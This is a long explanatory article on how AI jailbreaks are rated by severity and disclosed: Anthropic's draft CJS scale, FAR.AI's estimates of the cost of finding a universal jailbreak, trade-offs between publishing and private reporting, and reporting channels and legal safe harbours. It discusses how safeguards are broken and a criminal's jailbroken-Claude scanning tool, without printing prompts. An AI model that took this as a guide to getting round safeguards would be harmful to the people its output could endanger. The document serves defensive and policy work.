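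Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and says it had explicit approval to release the model. But Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google before Fable 5 was back online.

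## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

Suppose a developer receives three jailbreak reports on the same day. A role-play prompt made its model swear. A prompt that took a specialist two weeks to develop gets the model to write code for attacking one program. A prompt posted on Reddit gets the model to help with most kinds of hacking. An attack success rate would give all three equal weight because it records only whether each jailbreak worked. Staff who have time to fix only one need to know which would do the most harm if left unfixed.

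Governments also need to know how severe a jailbreak is, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a shared standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, to help developers decide which findings to deal with first and describe the risk consistently to governments and business partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The scale covers only cybersecurity, so the prompt that made the model swear would get no rating.

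### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gets from it, and the other two how soon it could cause trouble. Anthropic describes the ends of each axis roughly as follows:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
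| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

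Capability gain is about expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. A technique that needs hundreds of retries might eventually produce an exploit that would save an expert weeks of work, while a one-line prompt that works every time might produce only what a beginner could look up.

Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three, which is the expertise they wanted from the model.

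### From four scores to one level

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, one CJS-3 finding would be as serious as 25 CJS-1 findings, so a count of jailbreaks would be a poor summary of a model's security.

Adding scores to reach an exponential scale makes sense if each score works like a logarithm. Suppose that the danger is roughly a product:

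danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log danger = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log availability

The analogy fails when the attacker gains nothing. The product is then zero, but a sum of scores would still include the points for the other three axes, so a useless but well-known trick could be rated fairly serious. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring and rating the finding CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. A zero for breadth doesn't have this effect, so a jailbreak that exposes only one flaw can still get a high rating.

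The provisional level is a floor. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix it soon.
- It combines with other unfixed jailbreaks into something worse.

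The floor makes sense if underrating a jailbreak is a worse mistake than overrating it. It also keeps a developer from discounting an embarrassing result after scoring is finished. But the developer can still argue during scoring, and a company that wanted a low rating would argue about capability gain, because a zero there is enough to determine the rating.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j 2, which much Java software uses. The flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets, including websites, cloud services and servers, were vulnerable.

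If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker could have gotten into a sizeable share of the world's computers through a flaw no defender was watching for. Anthropic assumes here that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at the time.

If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. Assessors could raise the level in such a case, since the output alone would have justified an urgent response.

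If somebody used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0, because Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The rating would differ only because the attacker's other tools have improved.

A jailbreak that identifies Log4Shell rates a zero even though the flaw is still dangerous. Log4Shell has the maximum score of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* reports an EPSS score of about 0.976 for Log4Shell in February 2024, more than two years after its discovery. Unpatched systems were still in danger, but a jailbreak that identified the flaw would have given attackers nothing they didn't already have.

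### A casual success and a universal jailbreak

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples, one at each end of the scale. The CJS-0 example is an SQL injection of the kind common tutorials teach. (SQL injection means typing database commands into a web form that fails to screen them out.) The CJS-4 example is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack.

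The first is close to what a casual prober might get in an evening. The table below fills in plausible scores for both, and adds a version of the universal jailbreak that only a trusted tester knows about:

| Axis | Tutorial-level SQL injection, from a prompt on a forum | Public universal jailbreak | The same jailbreak, known only to a trusted tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because tutorials explain it | High, if the answers would help an expert | High |
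| Breadth | Not scored | High, since it works for many kinds of attack | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored, though it may work first time | High, if it needs no special skill | High |
| Discoverability | Not scored, though the prompt is public | Full score | Zero, if it took months to find |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 | Lower at first, but assessors can raise it |

The developer may still want to fix the jailbreak that produced the SQL injection, since the same prompt might work on a more serious request. If it does, the assessor should score the response to that request. This makes the scale harder to apply to casual reports, because an ordinary user has usually tried only one or two questions and doesn't know what else the prompt would unblock.

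The jailbreak in the last column could do as much damage as the public version if it leaked. It scores lower because an attacker is unlikely to have it today, but that could change quickly.

### What happened to CVSS

Anthropic modelled its jailbreak severity scale on CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the common way to discuss them for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns that organisations came to rely on CVSS for a purpose it served badly.

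Organisations began using CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but CVSS only rates how bad a flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can reach the affected system and whether the system matters to its owner. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing them at random, while organisations that used EPSS could cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that takes these factors into account.

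Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because capability gain and discoverability both depend on conditions at the time of scoring. But none of its four axes covers whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. AI developers can find this out more easily than most software companies can, because the attacks pass through their own servers. Searching recent traffic for the reported technique might help them decide which jailbreaks to fix first more than further debate about its breadth would.

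The scale also leaves out where the model is deployed. In Resilient Cyber's comparison, the same jailbreak could embarrass a company that uses the model as a customer-service chatbot, but shut down the business of one that lets the model change its live systems by itself. The developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Most organisations never made that adjustment with CVSS, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't make it here either.

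### Disputes over the score

Under Anthropic's draft, the company that built the safeguard and would have to pay for the repair can also decide how serious the jailbreak is. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to findings from outside testers but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these companies, and so speaks from direct experience but would also benefit if outside testers had more say.

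A written scale helps show where two parties disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. For the jailbreak that Amazon reported, Anthropic would probably have rated its capability gain at or near zero, while worried officials would have given it the top score. Without a direct test of what the technique could unlock, each side could have used the scale to reach the rating it already believed in.

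Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a group best known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws in general, and the writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Independent ownership would make the scale more credible, but an outside assessor would still need access to the developer's unrestricted model to measure capability gain properly.

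A jailbreak's severity rating can reasonably fall as ordinary tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise observes that an advanced ability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. But Anthropic counts other widely available AI models among the existing tools. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking other companies' models adds less capability, so those jailbreaks are rated less severe even though attackers are better equipped than before. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and developers should rescore old findings whenever either changes.

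Scoring discoverability also causes problems, because posting a technique raises its score. This is appropriate, since more people can then use the jailbreak. But if developers fix high-rated jailbreaks first, a frustrated reporter can get faster attention by posting the prompt, while someone who reports it privately gets a lower rating and may wait longer. Secrecy is also hard to verify, since a tester may keep a technique confidential without knowing that a criminal has already found it.

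### Other scales

By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had made a second proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a rating system in the style of CVSS that grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes, but none obviously corresponds to discoverability. If the Forum has left discoverability out, posting a jailbreak would not raise its rating, but the rating would be a weaker guide to how urgent the fix is. The Forum may instead treat discoverability as part of ease of deployment.

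The larger difference may be who is making the proposal. Anthropic's draft came from one company and its partners, whereas the Forum can ask all its members to use the same terms. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, which may include jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. This sharing is more useful if "high" means the same thing at every company. But the Forum's members are the developers whose models are being assessed, so the objection about self-grading still applies.

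*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty company 0DIN, also describes a scale, which runs from 0 to 10. A jailbreak's score depends on how many companies and models it affects, how many subjects it works for, and how dangerous the resulting answers are. Anthropic's scale has no axis for the number of models affected. That number matters a great deal to a government, because an attacker whose jailbreak works on every chatbot can still use it on the others after one company fixes it.

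### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A severity scale rates a jailbreak that somebody has already found, but it doesn't show how many others remain or how hard they are to find. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models.

The candidate jailbreaks were built from 67 techniques, such as role play and disguised text, found in published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

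The researchers first tested each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one field, which is a much looser standard than requiring it to work everywhere.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
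|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement also gives $58 as the price of an attack that worked on Grok in every field, but in the technical report $58 is the price of a jailbreak that works in at least one field. For cyber requests alone, the price was $24.

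Leaving aside a correction for candidates that resemble each other, the estimate works roughly like this:

expected cost ≈ cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that are universal

About 6.3% of random candidates were universal for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which explains most of the difference between their prices. Expertise helped even more than the raw counts show, because the expert wrote only half as many candidates. For Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal.

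The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are minimums. If none of 1,000 candidates works, the true share that work is probably between zero and 0.3%. Testing 10,000 candidates without a success would have raised the minimum price about tenfold, even with the same safeguards.

These minimums also apply only to one kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. Days before Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a UK agency had found universal jailbreaks that unlocked the model's dangerous cyber abilities (Kahn, 2026: *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*). FAR.AI's "none found" therefore means that common techniques, combined in advance, did not work, and it is not evidence that a skilled team would fail.

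The grading probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they were. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% of the successful ones in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been quite even, since the expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be with a better grader.

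### What the price adds to a severity rating

The cost of breaking a model reflects its defences as a whole, so it can show whether fixing a particular jailbreak achieves much. If a developer blocked one of the 385 expert jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, an attacker could use any of the other 384. Even if the blocked jailbreak had a high severity rating and the fix worked perfectly, the cost of breaking the model would hardly change. A developer in that position would do better to add another layer of safeguards than to fix reported jailbreaks one by one.

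The price also makes it possible to compare companies, which matters because an attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break. It also provides a check on the discoverability score. If a random search costing $58 finds a universal jailbreak, a similar one should score high even if nobody has posted it.

Severity also depends on what an attacker gets for the money. A $24 jailbreak that produces tutorial-level hacking advice would still be CJS-0, while a $20,000 one that finds a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell could be critical. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they added to existing tools. They argue that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, which goes somewhat further than the results they cite from Zhu and colleagues.

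The $58 estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to pay more or spend time building something similar, so the figures are more reliable for ranking than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

Newer models have come out since July, and the more recent tests measure different things. In November 2026 Gray Swan reported that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance for Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%. These results suggest that a gap between developers remains, but they can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures because a single break is much less than a universal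 jailbreak.

A developer could also score well on cost by making a model refuse nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that guards against this by measuring both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

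## Whether to publish, report or withhold a jailbreak

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak can publish it, report it privately to the developer or tell nobody. These choices can be combined. A finder may report a jailbreak first and publish it after a fix, or announce that it exists without releasing the prompt. In their pure forms, the choices affect four groups of people differently:

| | Publish the prompt | Report it privately | Tell nobody |
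|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Can copy it at once | Have to find it themselves | Have to find it themselves |
| The developer | Hears about it with everyone else and has to respond in public | Can fix it before it spreads, or put the work off | Has to notice it in the logs |
| Other researchers | Can test it and study defences against it | Learn nothing unless somebody publishes later | Learn nothing |
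| Users | Can see that a safeguard failed, but may get stricter filters | May get stricter filters without knowing why | Keep relying on a safeguard that doesn't work |

### Arguments for publishing

A developer can ignore an email more easily than a popular post. In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper's August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure. Posting the prompt would probably have drawn a faster response, but it would also have given the prompt to anyone who wanted such a weapon. Someone who finds a jailbreak can put much of the same pressure on the developer by setting a date for going public, as long as no agreement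 forbids it.

Publishing a jailbreak also lets outsiders check a disputed claim. The security professionals who protested against the Fable 5 shutdown had not read Amazon's report, so they could not judge its finding. If the prompt had been public, any of them could have tested it. However, a neutral tester can check a jailbreak without releasing it to everyone, and the public can check a published one only until the developer changes the safeguards.

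Other developers can learn from a published jailbreak too. Peng and colleagues showed that one example of an attack can be enough to train a filter that stops most attacks of the same kind. Companies can exchange examples privately instead, and the Frontier Model Forum has an agreement for this, but university researchers and small developers outside the Forum don't benefit. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

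Finally, customers and lawmakers have an interest in knowing how easily a model's safeguards fail. This is a good reason to publish results but a weaker reason to publish prompts, since readers of FAR.AI's leaderboard can compare how much it costs to break each model without seeing the jailbreaks.

### Arguments against publishing

The main argument against publishing a jailbreak is that it gives a working method to people who could not have found one themselves. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Such a group would save training time by copying a published prompt.

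The best reply to the case against publishing is that determined attackers will find a method anyway, and that public prompts tend to stop working once developers respond. This reply is more convincing for narrow jailbreaks that many people could find in an evening than for a universal jailbreak that took an expert 100 hours.

A jailbreak published in one community can also reach people who would never write a prompt themselves. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim, whom researchers at the security company Cato Networks had been following. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a forum tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Another member confirmed the methods in a detailed reply. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a commercial tool, built around jailbroken Claude models,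 that scans websites for weaknesses. The first 50 testers got free access.

Customers of this tool don't need to know how to jailbreak a model because Trim has already done it, much as FlowGPT's users did in 2023 when they packaged prompts with a model. But the case is weaker evidence against responsible publication than it may seem, because Trim wrote the tutorial for criminals and did not copy it from a researcher's report. The tool also combines the AI models with 14 conventional scanning programs, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak adds. Trim's claim that the tool can scan a target and write a report in under ten minutes comes from an advertisement.

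According to the forum post, Trim took a prompt in the tool from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Cato argues that knowing the exact wording helps an attacker plan around each instruction. That may have saved Trim some effort, but Anthropic publishes many of its system prompts and doesn't rely on their secrecy. The tutorial was online for almost 12 weeks before the tool appeared, so any developer watching the forum would have had time to test the methods.

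Another argument against publishing is that many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call such flaws transferable and warn that reporting them before everyone has a fix can increase the risk. If a finder publishes a jailbreak once the first company has fixed its model, attackers can use it on the other companies' models. The finder can warn every affected company first, but that takes work, and one slow company can delay publication.

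The decision is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have. A published jailbreak can help less skilled attackers, because pasting in a prompt takes far less skill than retraining a model. Skilled attackers don't need one, since they can remove the model's refusals with further training. Publishing also loses its main benefit, because no fix will reach the old copies.

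Security researchers sometimes publish flaws that nobody can fix. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes one in the phone's hardware, which Apple's software updates do not remove. Owners of affected phones can at least replace them, but people targeted by an attacker using an open-weight model have nothing they can replace to protect themselves.

### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

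As Anthropic notes in its post on Fable 5's safeguards, the security community has long held that finding software flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government has taken a similar position. A company that learns of a flaw in its server software can install an update, switch the software off or watch for attacks.

Defenders and researchers had to argue for years to get a workable system for reporting software flaws. Gleave and Barton-Cooper recommend CERT/CC as the model. This coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has taken such reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, arranges a period of secrecy while they prepare fixes, and then publishes an advisory. No single company controls the finding, so none can keep it secret forever.

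The comparison with software flaws is weakest on who can use a published warning. The potential victims of a software flaw are usually the people running the software, but the user of a jailbroken model is the attacker. A hospital can update its own servers, but it can't install anything that stops a stranger's chatbot from writing ransomware. Apart from the developer, businesses that build products on the model are best placed to act on a published jailbreak, because they can add their own filters or switch to another model.

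A jailbreak is also harder to fix completely than a software flaw, where a programmer can often correct the exact mistake. A classifier trained on a jailbreak learns roughly what to block, so it may miss variants and will block some harmless requests. An advisory about a fixed jailbreak can therefore help attackers find a new version that works.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas the software flaw Log4Shell remained dangerous for years because many owners had not updated their systems. If the fix covers the likely variants, publishing a jailbreak afterwards may therefore be safer than publishing the details of a software flaw.

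Some testers have begun to adapt the rules for disclosing security flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the non-profit AI evaluator Transluce treats universal jailbreaks much like security flaws. It will generally tell the developer first and go public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort. For problems such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case, considering whether a fix is feasible and whether publicity would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

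The policy allows Transluce to withhold dangerous details, especially if nobody can fix the model, and to keep some of its attack prompts secret so that a developer can't pass a retest merely by blocking the prompts it has seen. But Transluce's definition of a security flaw requires a specific, feasible fix, and universal jailbreaks may not have one. A developer can block one technique without fixing the weakness that made it possible, so it is debatable when the 60 days have served their purpose.

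### When each choice does the least harm

A simple model shows how the main considerations trade off. Suppose that N people would misuse a jailbreak if it were public, and that each would do an average amount of harm h per day until the developer fixed it. If publication leads to a fix in P days, the expected harm from publishing is

N × h × P

If the finder reports the jailbreak privately, it can be misused only by people who discover it for themselves. Suppose that q such people find it per day on average, and that the developer takes R days to fix it. Someone who finds it on day t can use it for the remaining R − t days. Adding this up over the whole period gives an expected harm of

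q × h × R² ÷ 2

The delay is squared because a longer wait lets more people find the jailbreak and gives each of them more time to use it. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the expected harm. Publishing does less harm than reporting privately if

R > √(2 × N × P ÷ q)

The harm per attacker, h, cancels out. A more dangerous jailbreak raises the cost of choosing badly but does not by itself favour either choice. These invented numbers show what does:

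| Situation | People who would copy it (N) | Days to fix if public (P) | Independent finders per day (q) | Publishing does less harm if a private fix takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 3 | 0.02 | 77 days |
| Others find it ten times as often | 20 | 3 | 0.2 | 24 days |
| Ten times as many people would copy it | 200 | 3 | 0.02 | 245 days |
| A fix takes a month even under pressure | 20 | 30 | 0.02 | 245 days |
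| Others find it often, and few new people would copy it | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 8 days |

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, P depends on the company that is slowest to fix it, because attackers can move to whichever model is still vulnerable. For an open-weight model, P may have no end. Publishing then does more harm by this calculation, unless the jailbreak gives attackers nothing useful, in which case h is zero and the decision can rest on the benefits of openness.

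Developers apply similar reasoning when they set deadlines for fixing software flaws. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that, for flaws it reports from January 2027, it will give others 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix other flaws. The limit stays at seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic explains that AI can help write fixes faster and that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

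In the simple model, q has risen. With everything else unchanged, q would have to rise ninefold to cut the break-even delay to a third. Anthropic reports more rediscovery but gives no figure, so the 30 days look like a judgment rather than a calculation.

The same reasoning suggests that different jailbreaks need different deadlines. If a random search can break a model with little compute, other people will probably find jailbreaks for it independently, so a short deadline makes sense. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find may rarely be rediscovered, so a longer wait would do less harm, provided the developer is working on a fix.

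In this model, withholding a jailbreak is never better than reporting it privately. The same people can discover it in either case, and the developer will usually take longer to fix a jailbreak it hasn't been told about. A user has reason to stay silent only when reporting has drawbacks, such as a ban, a legal threat or having to promise permanent secrecy.

The formula also treats each jailbreak separately. If developers knew that finders would never publish, they would have less reason to act quickly on any report. A finder can limit this problem by reporting privately and setting a deadline for publication. Even then, it usually makes sense to publish the result and a general description before the exact prompt.

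### Pliny's decision to withhold

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it, although Pliny leads a group committed to radical transparency and had publicised a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 a month earlier. Withholding a universal jailbreak is easier to defend than withholding a prompt that produces swear words, because many more people could misuse a universal jailbreak.

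Withholding the prompt kept attackers from copying it, but also kept outsiders from testing the claim. The announcement may carry a small risk, since knowing that a method exists gives other jailbreakers a reason to look for it. If the developer doesn't get the prompt either, it has nothing to reproduce and can only search its logs.

A jailbreak finding can be credible even if the prompt isn't published. Readers had good reason to believe that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI confirmed it in the model's system card, against its commercial interest. An independent jailbreaker could gain some of the same credibility by having a trusted tester run the prompt on new questions and publish the results without the method.

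### Where people can report a jailbreak

Finders who want to report a jailbreak privately have few good options. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete routes, and most of those had restrictive terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty add an email route that anybody can use. The main routes were:

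| Developer | Route | Who can use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Weapons bounty | Accepted participants | Participants need consent to disclose any jailbreak, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment or non-disclosure agreement. The finder coordinates publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
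| Anthropic | Email for jailbreaks and other safety problems | Anyone | The report must contain enough detail to reproduce the problem |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | Users | The button gives no receipt, and the form promises no action |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Anyone | No assurance of a personal reply |

Like OpenAI's public safety bounty, Meta's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper.

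Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email, so the article's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak is slightly too strong for that company. But the two Anthropic documents give different addresses, and neither clearly extends the promises made to people who report ordinary security flaws, so someone who reports a jailbreak can't be sure what protection they have. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary flaws within three business days but lists adversarial testing of its models as out of scope.

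Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle problems with model content, which need long-term work across several fields. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The general weakness may take years to solve, but that is no reason to leave a known technique unblocked for weeks. Google's feedback button has no place to describe a method, so it is poorly suited to reporting a universal jailbreak, even if somebody reads every complaint.

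Legal caution may explain why some jailbreak reports go unanswered. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that a written record of a known danger could later help people sue the developer for negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge an unsolicited report. This incentive is plausible, but a small or badly organised safety team could explain an unanswered email just as well.

### Secrecy agreements and a shared reporting system

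Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose. A bounty for biological jailbreaks collects prompts and answers that could help someone build a weapon if a careless participant posted them. But a complete ban on discussing the findings is broader than this purpose requires. It can stop a participant from telling the public that a developer took six months to fix a serious jailbreak, even if this information wouldn't help an attacker.

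The bounty agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly permits such warnings, which suggests a developer can offer a reporting route without demanding permanent silence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think Anthropic adopted the more open terms because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because cyberattacks are less dangerous than weapons.

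Under one proposal, the prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Participants could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Companies would publish the rules they use to judge severity, accept reports all year and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

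In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a third party to receive reports, judge them by a common standard, warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. This would remove much of the finder's burden, but it would also create a single collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. The organisation would therefore need strong security and should keep sensitive prompts no longer than necessary.

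Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar centre in 2025, in a summary of a paper by 34 authors. Their standard flaw report includes the system, the time, steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. For unwanted answers, they also recommend reporting how often the problem occurs. This would make a jailbreak report much more useful than a screenshot, because the developer would know whether to expect the jailbreak to work once in two tries or once in a hundred.

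In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that prepares one report for many recipients. They estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The form shows up to 30 questions, depending on the case, and requires answers to six. The system was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

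People who find a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC, whose staff have decades of experience handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the staff review reports and, when one merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. But CERT/CC can't train a developer's classifier or force the developer to act, so this route will work for jailbreaks only if developers cooperate.

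### Bans, terms of service and legal risk

A hobbyist who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to breaking the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that outside researchers do. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times while he investigated whether its image generator copied protected work, at a cost of nearly $300.

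Longpre and colleagues drew partly on their own experiences and informal discussions, so they can't show how common suspensions were. They also point out that their sample leaves out people who were too afraid to start. Those who did start sometimes chose less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts.

Two US laws add to the uncertainty. A developer might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. How either law applies to jailbreaking a chatbot is complicated, but companies have used the first against security researchers. In its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

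Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore access after a mistaken suspension. With only the legal promise, a company could still stop the research by suspending the researcher's account.

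One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise could depend on what people did, so someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to attack a company would have broken the rules and lost the protection, whatever they called themselves. The technical promise is harder to keep, because the developer has to decide during testing whether an account is dangerous. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could review suspensions afterwards.

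Advance vetting suits professional researchers better than casual users, who seldom plan their attempts or belong to a university. A fair way to appeal bans would help casual users more. Bans may also inconvenience honest testers more than criminals. Trim reportedly bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4, but a hobbyist who loses a personal account may lose years of conversations and paid work.

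A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy did not clearly cover testing whether a model gives harmful answers. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to produce even for a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to set out what researchers may do.

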